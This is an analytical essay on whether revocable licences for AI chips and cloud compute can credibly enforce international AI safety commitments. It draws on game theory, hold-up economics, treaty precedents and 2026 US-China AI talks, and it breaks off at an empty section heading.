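# Can revocable compute licences credibly enforce international AI safety commitments?

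## What a revocable compute licence is and what it would enforce

A revocable compute licence permits its holder to obtain or use computing power for artificial intelligence for a fixed period. The grantor can withdraw the licence, or decline to renew it, if the holder breaks an agreed safety rule. This computing power, usually called "compute" in the field, comes mostly from specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models.

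Revocable compute licences appeal to people who worry about AI because states have few other ways to hold one another to promises about it. No court can make a government abandon a training run, but a government that controls the supply of chips can stop supplying them. Several researchers have sketched bargains based on this power, in which one state or coalition (the supplier) gives another state (the recipient) access to compute in return for a safety commitment. The recipient loses that access if it breaches the commitment. A recipient tempted to do so would have to weigh its gain against how likely the supplier is to find out, how likely the supplier is then to act, and how much the access is worth.

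### Why chips

AI development also needs data, electricity and skilled people, but chips are probably the easiest of these to withhold. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that few firms make them, with between one and three companies at many steps in the supply chain. By comparison, each of the goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinates nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The most important chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield and co-authors estimate that the most advanced AI chips are less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a supplier could ration them without restricting the chips used in phones and cars.

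AI chips are also expensive in the quantities needed for frontier training. Belfield extrapolated in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030 might need tens of millions of chips of the H100 class (Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time), 5 gigawatts of power, and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Few buyers can pay for that, and nobody can easily hide it. New generations of chips make old ones uncompetitive within months or years, so a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep ordering. Belfield calls this point crucial, since a supplier's threat to withhold the next generation only works on a buyer who needs it.

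All of this assumes that progress in AI continues to come in large part from more compute. Belfield acknowledges this, and grants that the case would weaken if scaling failed, or if better algorithms or training distributed across many sites took over. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, observe that the models one can train with a fixed amount of compute get rapidly better as algorithms and data improve. Old chips therefore fall further behind newer ones even as the models they can train become more capable. Falling behind matters more to a state that wants to win a commercial race, but the absolute gain matters more to a supplier that wants to prevent a dangerous capability from existing at all, and it weakens that supplier's leverage.

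### Three forms of access, and what revocation takes away

An export licence is a government's permission for a company to ship chips abroad. Revoking it stops future deliveries, but chips that have already arrived keep running. The harm to the recipient builds up over months or years as competitors install newer hardware. The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips through such licences since 2022.

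Rented access works differently, because the recipient never owns the chips. It pays a cloud company for time on machines in the provider's data centre, often in a third country, and the provider can close the account within hours. The recipient keeps whatever it has downloaded, including the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of anything it has finished training. For years the chip controls did not cover this route. As TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains, a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could still rent time on one. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued a rule on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need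 a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Washington can therefore grant or refuse rented access as well, although it acts on the Chinese customer indirectly, through the data centre's owner.

An operating licence would be a signed digital key that a chip needs to keep working. Belfield calls this remote enforcement. A small co-processor on the chip needs regularly renewed certificates from an outside party, and without one the chip slows down or stops. Revocation would take effect when the current key expired, so a supplier issuing thirty-day keys would wait at most thirty days. The recipient would keep its building, power supply, engineers and chips, but the chips would no longer work. Whether an owner with physical access to the chip could defeat the lock is a separate engineering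 problem.

Under all these arrangements the recipient keeps its finished models, so timing matters. The most capable systems take months to train, so if the breach is starting a forbidden training run, stopping deliveries will usually come too late to interrupt it. Closing a cloud account or letting a key expire could end the run halfway. Once the run is over and the recipient has copied the weights, the supplier cannot get the model back, though it can limit how widely the model runs, since running it also takes chips. From then on revocation is mostly a punishment, and it protects anyone only if the recipient expected it beforehand.

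### What the recipient would promise

A limit on the size of training runs is the commitment that fits compute most naturally. Size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and anything above 10²⁴ is illegal. These limits are severe. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would already exceed the legal maximum. Executive Order 14110, a US measure that Belfield discusses, had asked for extra scrutiny only above 10²⁶.

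An inspector can check a ceiling by counting chips and the hours they run. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time would need about 79 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but a thousand of them would need only a month. An inspector enforcing the lower ceiling would thus have to account for clusters of a thousand chips, which are much harder to spot than a 5-gigawatt campus, so lowering the limit makes violations harder to detect.

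Safety testing is harder to define precisely. Belfield sets out increasingly strict duties for companies that a state could adopt as a condition of access to compute: tell the government before a large training run, then submit a risk assessment, then share the results of safety tests, and eventually wait for a regulator's permission before release. A state could do all of this badly and still formally comply. One suggestion is therefore to give independent testers access to the model, perhaps including its weights, which companies and rival governments would be very reluctant to hand over. Belfield adds a duty to protect weights from theft, and notes that no company then met even the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

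Inspection would support the other promises, and some of it could be done remotely. In one scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing about what it was computing. Inspectors who visit in person could check only a random sample of racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment. States have resisted visits before. Soviet objections to on-site inspection obstructed arms control for much of the Cold War, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to oversee civilian nuclear power, did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s. But if a state promises to admit inspectors and then refuses them entry, the breach is easy to see.

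Finally, the recipient would promise not to resell chips or pass them on to a state without a licence. Belfield's version records each advanced chip in a registry under a unique identity. The registry could begin with reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is held responsible.

### Who would hold the power to revoke

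The United States currently holds most of the power to grant and revoke compute licences. It decides on export licences for its own companies' chips and presses its allies to match its rules. A single government can act fast, but the recipient has to trust that government's politics for as long as the licence lasts.

Belfield's main proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement, would share the power to withhold chips among a coalition. It borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose Article III restricts exports of nuclear material to states without IAEA safeguards. A new International AI Agency would write safeguards for AI and judge which countries comply. The agency would have no chips of its own to withhold, so the states that make chips would enforce its findings by refusing to sell large quantities of advanced chips to any country it had not found compliant. A country that returned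 to compliance could have its case reviewed. Belfield imagines four phases, starting with the registry, followed by audits, then security features on the chips, and finally the withholding of chips from states outside the scheme.

Belfield argues that chip-making states would take part because they would not want to export to a "compute haven", a country that undercuts their safety rules in the way a tax haven undercuts taxes. This is plausible for small states with lax rules but less so for a large, lucrative customer. Belfield concedes that withholding chips rewards smugglers and encourages home-grown supply chains, and that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a division into trusted and untrusted states. Belfield also thinks an agency made up of US allies, without China, is the more likely outcome. The agreement would still offer China a path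 to more chips if it could show compliance, but Chinese officials would not have helped write the rules.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) gives a larger role to an international body. Its proposed International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, leaving each state to regulate its own companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. An uncertified state could therefore lose export markets as well as chips, which matters for any state that can make its own chips but still hopes to sell abroad. The scheme could also make enforcing both bans a condition of certification, so a member that was lenient with an ally would risk losing its own certification.

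Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a likely cause of human extinction, have drafted an agreement that would begin with the two rivals, the United States and China. Together they would sit on an Executive Council, locate existing chips, track new ones, and monitor how their owners use them. The plan also includes export controls on chips and chip-making inputs, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, the disruption of dangerous projects. Compliant countries would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Restricting chip supply would mainly put pressure on third countries. Neither the United States nor China is simply the other's supplier, and each would rely heavily on its own intelligence services to check on the other. Scher and colleagues want nearly every state to join because they think a Chinese company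 would catch up about six months into a US-only pause, and somebody else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a US–Chinese one. They admit that the political will for any of this does not yet exist.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China have made very few AI safety commitments that a revocable compute licence could enforce, and none involves a licence. In 2026 they said they would resume official talks on AI safety, after two years without any. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) argued that the talks had to stay apart from the wider economic contest. It also reported a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks might become another attempt to contain Chinese technology. A revocable compute licence would tie a safety promise to the goods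 the two countries are fighting over, which would strengthen the suspicions of officials who already fear containment.

The separation did not last long in practice. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the preparatory exchanges were part of trade consultations. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments set up a dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The Chinese list, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts the dialogue and the channel together in seventh place out of eight. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China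 agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would warrant using the channel.

Expectations were a little higher for the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said beforehand that the two sides expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. A licence might include a commitment to such testing, but sharing good practice obliges no one to test anything. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that President Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent also said that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,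 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Nothing in either government's announcements offers China more chips for safer conduct or threatens it with fewer for a breach. A bargain over compute would have to begin by creating that link. The US government made its new rule on rented compute public on 16 November, three days before the two presidents met, and disputes over export controls stayed open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent told the same interviewers that US companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

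### Some terms from game theory

Arguments about international AI safety agreements often draw on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is already the rational choice for each state. If they are right, a revocable compute licence would do little beyond reassuring each side. If one side sees a gain in cheating, the prospect of losing the licence has to outweigh that gain.

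A sunk cost is money that no later decision can recover. The money a state has spent on a data centre's foundations is sunk whether or not the chips arrive.

Backward induction means working out the last move first and reasoning back from there. For example, a tenant who knows that the landlord could never find a replacement concludes that the landlord won't evict them, since the flat would sit empty, and so stops paying rent.

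Repeated play means that the same parties deal with each other many times, so a party that cheats now loses future business. A shopkeeper who depends on regular customers, for example, has a reason not to short-change them.

The last two ideas can conflict. Suppose, with invented figures, that access to compute is worth 10 a year to the recipient, that a breach brings a single gain of 25, and that the supplier always notices a breach and cuts off access for good. With three more years of access ahead, the recipient would lose 30 by breaching, so it keeps its promise. With two years ahead, it would lose only 20, so it breaches. If both sides know that the arrangement ends after year ten, the recipient will breach in year eight. The supplier foresees this and refuses to deliver that year. The recipient then has no later access to lose in year seven, so it breaches then instead. The same reasoning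 runs back to year one, and the deal never starts. An open-ended arrangement avoids this problem because neither side knows which round will be the last. Chip sales have no announced final round, but a state that expects to make good enough chips of its own by a certain year has something close to one.

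## When a threat to revoke is believed

In its simplest form, a revocable compute licence is a game with three moves. The supplier grants access to compute. The recipient then keeps its safety commitment or breaches it. If the supplier discovers a breach, it either revokes the licence or leaves it in place. The recipient has to predict that response when deciding whether to keep its commitment.

### What the recipient compares

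Write g for the recipient's gain from a breach, p for the chance that the supplier detects it, q for the chance that the supplier then revokes, and V for the value of the access lost. A recipient that complies keeps V. A recipient that breaches gains g for certain and loses its access with probability p × q, so it can expect g + (1 − p × q) × V. Compliance is at least as good when V is no smaller than that sum, which simplifies to

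g ≤ p × q × V

The threat of revocation deters a breach if the licensee would gain less from it than p × q × V, where p is the chance that the supplier detects the breach, q is the chance that it then revokes access, and V is the value of that access to the licensee. If the supplier detects 80% of breaches, revokes access after half of those, and grants access worth 100, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 100, or 40. The threat would then deter a breach worth 35 but not one worth 45. Perfect detection would raise the limit only to 50, whereas certain revocation after detection would raise it to 80. Because the three terms are multiplied, a supplier that never revokes access deters no breaches, however many it detects.

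A model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how much detection a firm threat needs. Two countries pause frontier AI development, and if one catches the other advancing in secret, it restarts its own programme. In Gan's illustrative figures, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a secret advance that the rival fails to answer is worth 3.2, and the race that follows a discovery is worth 1.0. In the terms used here, g is 0.7 and V is 2.2. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a secret advance if the rival always responds, but 64% is needed if it responds only half the time.

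V covers only what the recipient cannot replace, so a reserve of chips lowers it. V also depends on how generous the deal was, because a supplier that provides few chips has little to take away.

### What the supplier compares

A supplier can announce any q it likes, but the recipient will work out for itself what the supplier would do after a breach. By then the threat has already failed to prevent the breach, and carrying it out costs money. The supplier revokes only if

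harm averted + value of reputation > lost revenue + cost of retaliation

Harm averted is the further damage that a cut-off would still prevent. Reputation is what the supplier gains from having kept its word when it later deals with this recipient and others. Suppose the harm averted is worth 25 and reputation 5, while the losses are 20 in revenue and 15 from retaliation. The supplier gains 30 by revoking but loses 35, so it protests and keeps selling. The recipient can do the same calculation, so it sets q at zero, and the 40 of deterrence in the earlier example disappears. If reputation is worth 15 instead, the gain rises to 40, which exceeds the loss of 35, so the supplier would revoke and q is one.

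The value of q falls between zero and one when the recipient is unsure of the supplier's costs. Suppose reputation is still 15 and the recipient thinks retaliation could cost the supplier anything from 0 to 40, with every figure equally likely. The supplier would revoke whenever the cost was below 20, so q is 0.5. A supplier that visibly prepares for retaliation, for instance by finding other sources for goods the recipient might withhold, raises q.

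The revenue at stake is large. New US export limits would lose Nvidia $8 billion in sales in a single quarter of 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Most of that loss falls on the company, but a government can also acquire a stake. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an arrangement under which Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to China if they gave the US government 15% of the revenue. On $8 billion of sales, that share would be $1.2 billion, which the government would lose from its own budget if it stopped those sales to enforce a commitment.

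Engineers' assessments usually leave these costs out. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. That is a reasonable division of labour, but most of those frictions belong on the right-hand side of the supplier's inequality, and even a perfect off-switch would not reduce them.

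A cut-off also averts less harm the later it comes, so late detection weakens the threat even when detection is certain. If the supplier learns of a forbidden training run only after the recipient has copied the finished model, a cut-off might avert harm worth 5 instead of 25. The supplier would then act only if reputation were worth more than 30.

A supplier may also hold back because it fears setting off a race. In Gan's model, a country restarts development after a breach only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the added cost and danger of racing, which is true with the illustrative payoffs above. Gan also tests a case where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leading country would then rather wait than respond, and no amount of monitoring can deter its rival. The threat to restart becomes credible only after about six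 months of safety research during the pause, which makes a race less dangerous. Withholding chips is a milder response than joining a race, so the problem should be less severe for a licence, unless a cut-off would push the recipient into racing on its own hardware.

### Repeated play and the temptation to forgive

Reputation tipped the balance in the example, and it exists because states deal with one another again. The political scientist Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, worked out when that is enough to hold a deal together. In the model, a state that cheats earns a per year until the other side notices and responds, which takes a time Δ. After that, cooperation ends for good and the cheat pays a cost c every year. If cooperation is worth z a year and the state discounts the future at a rate r, it keeps the deal when

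r × Δ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

With a = 2 and both c and z at 0.5 (invented figures), the right-hand side is about 0.51. A state that discounts the future at 10% a year will keep the deal if the other side would respond within about five years, while one that discounts at 50% will keep it only if the response would come within a year. A government that expects the AI race to be settled soon is likely to resemble the more impatient state.

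Real states would struggle to carry out the punishment that Fearon assumes for convenience, a "grim trigger" that ends cooperation for good after a breach. As the economist Barrett (1998) explains in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, both sides would do better to start again than to stay estranged forever, and since diplomats can meet, nothing stops them from agreeing to do so. A recipient that expects cooperation to resume has little reason to fear the trigger.

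Barrett's alternative is a strategy called Getting-Even, in which a country that cheated resumes cooperating while the others withhold their own cooperation for as long as it had cheated. For example, a recipient that had run an illegal cluster for six months would return to its training limit and go six months without new chips. In Barrett's two-country game, the injured country has no reason to end the punishment early, because it benefits from the other's cooperation without the burden of its own.

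A supplier that regards every chip delivery as a strategic concession benefits from withholding chips after a breach. One that regards deliveries mainly as sales loses money every month it withholds them and will be tempted to resume early. The threat to revoke is therefore more believable from a supplier that dislikes selling chips, but a recipient might reasonably worry that such a supplier would revoke without a breach.

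Countries could negotiate away the Kyoto Protocol's penalty for excess emissions. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) describes how a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in one period had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next. But the country also had to agree to its own cap for that next period, and it could hold out for a generous one. It could also miss the target again and carry the penalty forward. A sanctioned recipient that negotiates the terms of its next compute licence would be in much the same position.

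### Smaller cuts

A supplier unwilling to revoke all access might still withdraw part of it. In the earlier case where reputation was worth only 5, the supplier backed down. Suppose it cuts off only 40% of the compute, and that harm averted, revenue and retaliation all shrink in proportion while reputation stays at 5. The supplier now gains 10 + 5 and loses 8 + 6, a net gain of 1, so it acts. With p still at 0.8, the threat deters gains of up to 0.8 × 1 × 40 = 32, whereas the threat of full revocation deterred nothing.

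On these figures, the supplier will not go beyond a 50% cut, so it cannot deter any breach worth more than 40. Barrett argues more generally in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000) that larger violations need harsher punishments, which usually harm the punisher more. Graduated cuts are therefore well suited to deterring late reports and obstructed inspections, but much less effective against a training run that a state believes will give it a decisive lead.

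The calculation also depends on the recipient retaliating in proportion to the cut. If it retaliates as strongly against a 40% cut as against a full one, the supplier again loses 15 to retaliation. Its total loss is then 23, which exceeds the gain of 15, so the threat of a 40% cut isn't credible either.

### Licences that lapse

Another approach is to make revocation the default, so that access ends unless the licence is renewed. An operating licence enforces this on the chip itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version whose key expires after a set amount of computation instead of a set time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have a central authority approve or refuse each renewal. Chips with enforcement features good enough for a treaty do not yet exist, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI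 Compute* (2026), but an ordinary export licence with an end date works on the same principle for future deliveries.

Under such a licence, the supplier can punish a breach by letting it expire. But it weighs the same gains and losses when deciding whether to renew. With the original figures, refusing would gain it 30 but lose it 35 through forgone revenue and retaliation, so it renews.

Expiry does change the politics inside the supplier's government. Suppose a licence decision needs the agreement of both a trade ministry and a defence ministry. A reluctant trade ministry can then block a revocation, but if the licence expires unless renewed, a worried defence ministry can end it by refusing to agree. Expiry may also look less hostile than open revocation and so provoke less retaliation, although a recipient whose data centres have just shut down may see little difference. In the example,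 the harm from retaliation would have to fall from 15 to below 10 before refusing to renew became worthwhile.

The default is also easy to weaken. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider chips that enforce a shared set of rules, with each rule update lasting for a limited time that is extended if the parties disagree. The extension protects chip owners from a deadlock. If a licence had the same provision, the chips would keep running whenever the parties disputed whether a breach had occurred.

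### Coalitions and automatic rules

A single supplier may hesitate to revoke because it would face all the retaliation. A coalition spreads the retaliation among its members, but the chance that it revokes depends heavily on its voting rule. For example, five chip-making states might each have an independent 80% chance of favouring revocation after a breach. The probability of revocation, q, is then 0.33 if all five must agree to revoke and 0.94 if any three are enough. If renewal needs all five to agree, q is almost 1, but a single hostile member can also end the licence of a recipient that has complied.

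In practice the votes would hardly be independent, because a cut-off helps some members and hurts others. Kyoto's rules allowed members to suspend a violator's right to trade emission permits. Barrett points out that suspending a large seller would raise permit prices and hurt buyers, while suspending a large buyer would hurt sellers. A chip embargo would divide a coalition similarly. Members that make chips would lose sales, and members that only buy them might get their orders sooner.

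States that gain from enforcing a threat can make it more credible by compensating those that lose. Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled a climate coalition that threatens to embargo free riders. For some parameter values, the embargo would have stabilised an otherwise unstable agreement, but the threat to impose it was not credible. In some of those cases, payments between coalition members made the threat credible. Members of a chip coalition could likewise compensate the state whose companies lost the most orders, if the other members gained enough from enforcement to pay.

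Large coalitions face a further difficulty, because punishment hurts every member that takes part. In Barrett's 1998 model, b is what a country that isn't cooperating gains from each country that is, c is the cost of cooperating, and d is what a cooperating country gains from each cooperator, itself included. Full cooperation survives renegotiation among at most (b + c) / d countries. That limit is two countries when b and d are 3 and c is 4, and 150 when b and d are 1 and c is 149. The model treats all countries as identical and describes a benefit that no country can be excluded from, so its numbers don't carry over to chip sales. Its reasoning still applies, because the more members suffer from the punishment, the more of them would rather overlook the breach.

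The most ambitious form of delegation lets a machine decide whether to revoke a licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a processor attached to the chip that can enforce a set of rules. The power to change those rules could lie with anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. A rule that revokes licences automatically removes hesitation when a breach occurs. But the states that can change the rule can also suspend it, so the temptation to forgive moves to the next vote on the rules. The rule also works only for breaches that a chip can detect. A chip can count its own operations against a limit, but it can't tell whether a company's safety testing was honest.

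### Rival suppliers

The calculations so far assume that the recipient has no other source of chips. Suppose a rival offers replacement chips that recover 60 of the 100 lost. V falls to 40, and with the original p and q the deterrence limit falls from 40 to 16. The rival also weakens the supplier's reason to revoke. If the forbidden training run can continue on the rival's chips, revocation might avert harm worth 10 instead of 25. Even a supplier with a reputation worth 15 would then gain 25 and lose 35 by revoking, so it would not revoke. It may also lose more revenue than before, since the customer might never return.

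Few firms make advanced chips, so for now few rivals could fill the gap left by a cut-off. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports similar concentration in the memory and lithography machines that chip plants need. If the owners of those plants all follow the same policy, the lost supply is hard to replace. If one of them keeps selling, it can take the others' customers, and the other suppliers know this when they decide whether to enforce.

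### Penalties worth carrying out

Barrett's best example of a credible penalty is the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty bans trade in those chemicals, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. Members had a selfish reason to apply the ban, because without it production would have moved to countries outside the treaty and undermined the members' own cuts. Economists call this leakage. When Russia threatened not to comply, members indicated that they would restrict its trade, and the threat was enough to make it comply.

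Belfield's argument about "compute havens" relies on the same mechanism. Leakage to a haven increases the harm that the supplier averts by revoking. The size of the increase depends on whether AI companies would move there and how much the supplier would care if they did.

The Montreal Protocol had other advantages that chips lack. The companies that made the old chemicals were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market for the one it closed. A chip company that loses a customer for safety reasons has no obvious substitute to sell it. Rich members also contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007 to cover poorer countries' compliance costs, which made the threat of a trade ban easier to defend as fair. Barrett warns that a harsh penalty without such legitimacy may simply provoke retaliation.

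In an earlier paper, *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (1997), Barrett found that a credible threat of trade sanctions could sustain full cooperation if the treaty also required a minimum number of participants. When cooperation is full, nobody restricts trade, which is why successful threats are hard to find in data on sanctions.

After the United States put tariffs on steel in 2002 and lost the resulting case at the World Trade Organization, the European Union planned to tax American goods in return. It chose goods that would hurt the US government politically at little cost to Europe, including citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. A compute supplier could similarly start by withdrawing whatever the recipient values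 most for each dollar of sales the supplier would lose.

Neither example involved a prize as large as the one governments see in advanced AI. Barrett finds that cooperation is often hardest to sustain where it would bring the largest gains, because those cases need the stiffest penalties. A government that promises to stop frontier training gives up far more than one that promises to report it. Enforcing the promise to stop therefore requires a larger V, and the supplier has to be willing to forgo more to take that V away.

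### Why a long future can delay agreement

A long future makes a threat of lost cooperation more effective. Fearon's main result is that it also makes the deal harder to reach. Before states can enforce an agreement they have to choose one, and the more years it will last, the more it pays to hold out for better terms. The model gives the two states a choice between two deals, worth x and y to the first state and 1 − x and 1 − y to the second, with x larger than y. Each waits for the other to give in, and pays its own yearly cost (c₁ or c₂) while it waits. If they don't settle at once, the expected delay is

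(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and the states discount the future at 10% a year. The expected delay before they sign is one year, and it rises to two years if the discount rate is 5%. More patient states therefore take longer to sign an agreement, even though their patience also makes them more reluctant to cheat on it.

The result assumes that there are only two deals to choose from. Fearon acknowledges that when states can make any offer and know each other's interests, standard models predict immediate agreement. Long standoffs can return when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, as seems true of bargaining over AI. Tingley found a related danger when one side expects its bargaining position to improve. The more the other side cares about the future, the more reason it has to choose conflict now. A supplier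 watching a recipient build its own chip industry could reason this way.

In Fearon's model, the parties settle shorter agreements faster because less is at stake. This suggests short compute licences, but a one-year licence that nobody expects to be renewed puts only one year of access at risk. If both sides expect renewals, V is larger again, and so is the gain from bargaining hard over the first terms.

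Fearon also predicts that when states doubt any deal could be enforced, they will discuss how to make enforcement possible, sign something vague, or not bargain at all. The AI dialogue that the United States and China set up in September 2026, with the stated purpose of exchanging views, is consistent with that prediction. It is equally consistent with being the first step toward something more serious, since rivals rarely begin with penalties.

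## Hold-up after the data centre is built

A recipient has to spend heavily on land, power, cooling and engineers before it can use a compute licence, and it cannot get most of that money back. The supplier can then threaten to withdraw the licence over a safety breach, as both sides intended, but also over a tariff or a military base. Economists call it hold-up when one party uses the other's sunk investment to demand better terms.

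*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the classic example of hold-up. Suppose an owner installs a printing press for a publisher at $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 in fixed costs and $1,500 in running costs. Once installed, the press would bring in only $1,000 a day if the owner moved it, and the only other publisher nearby would pay $3,500. The first publisher can now claim financial trouble and cut its payment to just over $3,500. The owner will accept because the alternatives pay less, though nobody would have bought a press on those terms.

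The press earns $3,000 a day more in its present use than it would if moved, and this difference is its quasi-rent. The publisher can capture $2,000 of it before the owner turns to the rival. The owner may have had dozens of publishers to choose from beforehand, so hold-up doesn't require a monopoly at the start.

The press owner can also demand better terms from the publisher, because a newspaper that cannot print tonight loses tomorrow's sales. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait, generally don't. Like a newspaper, a company racing to train a frontier model loses out if it has to wait.

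### A data centre that costs 10

Suppose, using invented figures, that a data centre costs $10 billion to build and earns $15 billion over its life with a licence, but is worth only $2 billion without one, perhaps as a warehouse. Before building, the recipient expects to gain $5 billion. Once the $10 billion is spent, the recipient would pay up to $13 billion to keep the licence, which is the difference between $15 billion and $2 billion. The supplier can therefore demand more than the project's entire expected gain. Even if the two sides split the $13 billion evenly, the recipient pays $6.5 billion and ends up $1.5 billion worse off than if it had never built.

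A second supplier would help the recipient. If a rival's licence let the same building earn 9, the first supplier could demand at most 6, and an even split would leave the recipient with a profit of 2. But switching is rarely so easy. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that replacing a chip may mean rewriting software and retraining engineers, even where a comparable chip exists.

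The recipient's exposure helps a supplier enforce a safety commitment. The value of the access the recipient would lose, V, rises from 5 before construction to 13 afterwards. With p × q at 0.4, as in the earlier example, the threat of revocation deters a breach worth up to 2 before construction and up to 5.2 afterwards.

The supplier can easily lose this advantage by raising its licence fees. If fees rise by 8 over the life of the building, continued access is worth only 5 to the recipient, and the threat again deters no more than 2. If they rise by the full 13, the recipient loses nothing when the licence is revoked, so the threat gives it no reason to keep its safety commitment. A government that uses chips to extract trade concessions therefore reduces its leverage to enforce a limit on training.

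A sensible recipient will anticipate this and build only if it thinks the chance of a demand for the full 13 is below 5/13, or about 38%. A much smaller chance would deter it from a less profitable project. If the data centre earned 11 instead of 15, the recipient would stand to gain 1 but could lose 9 to a demand, so an 11% chance of that demand would be enough to stop it from building.

The recipient can also build a less specialised data centre. Klein and colleagues expect firms that fear hold-up to choose less specialised equipment, keep standby facilities and hold larger inventories, all of which cost money. In our example, the recipient might spend an extra 1 on a data centre that accepts several makers' chips and would be worth 7 without the licence. Its expected gain falls from 5 to 4, but its maximum loss to the supplier falls from 13 to 8. The threat of revocation then deters breaches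 worth up to 3.2, down from 5.2.

### Why a contract doesn't settle the matter

Specifying in advance when the supplier may revoke is often not enough to prevent hold-up. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore, building on Hart's work with Sanford Grossman, explained why in the 1980s and 1990s. The parties cannot describe everything that might happen, prove to a court some of the facts they both know, or bind themselves never to renegotiate. Where the contract does not settle what happens, whoever controls the asset decides, and the other party invests less because it expects a smaller share of the returns.

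A compute licence has large gaps because nobody writing one in 2026 can list the training methods that will be dangerous in 2030. Somebody will have to judge whether a new method breaches the licence. Under an operating licence, the holder of the signing key makes that judgement, even though the recipient has bought the chips.

Clear wording would not remove the danger either. Klein and colleagues note that a press owner can threaten to withdraw illegally, because the publisher would suffer long before a court ruled. Similarly, a supplier that wrongly let a key expire could idle a data centre for months during the legal dispute.

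Hold-up is even harder for states to prevent, since they often lack a court to go to. In *States Held Hostage*, the political scientist Allison Carnegie (2014) argues that states forgo productive investments when these would let another state extract political concessions. If so, an institution that helps enforce agreements should help most between states that distrust each other. Consistent with this, Carnegie found that the World Trade Organization increased trade most between politically dissimilar members. Membership also increased trade in goods that depend heavily on contracts, and it raised fixed investment.

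This is probably the best statistical evidence that hold-up matters between governments, though it applies only partly to chips. The US government justifies its chip controls by citing national security, where trade rules leave governments the most freedom. Carnegie (2015) also reports, in *Reduced Effectiveness of Coercion*, that institutions which solve hold-up in trade displace coercion into other areas of policy. A treaty that stopped a supplier from using chips as political leverage might lead it to use loans or visas instead.

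### Assurance

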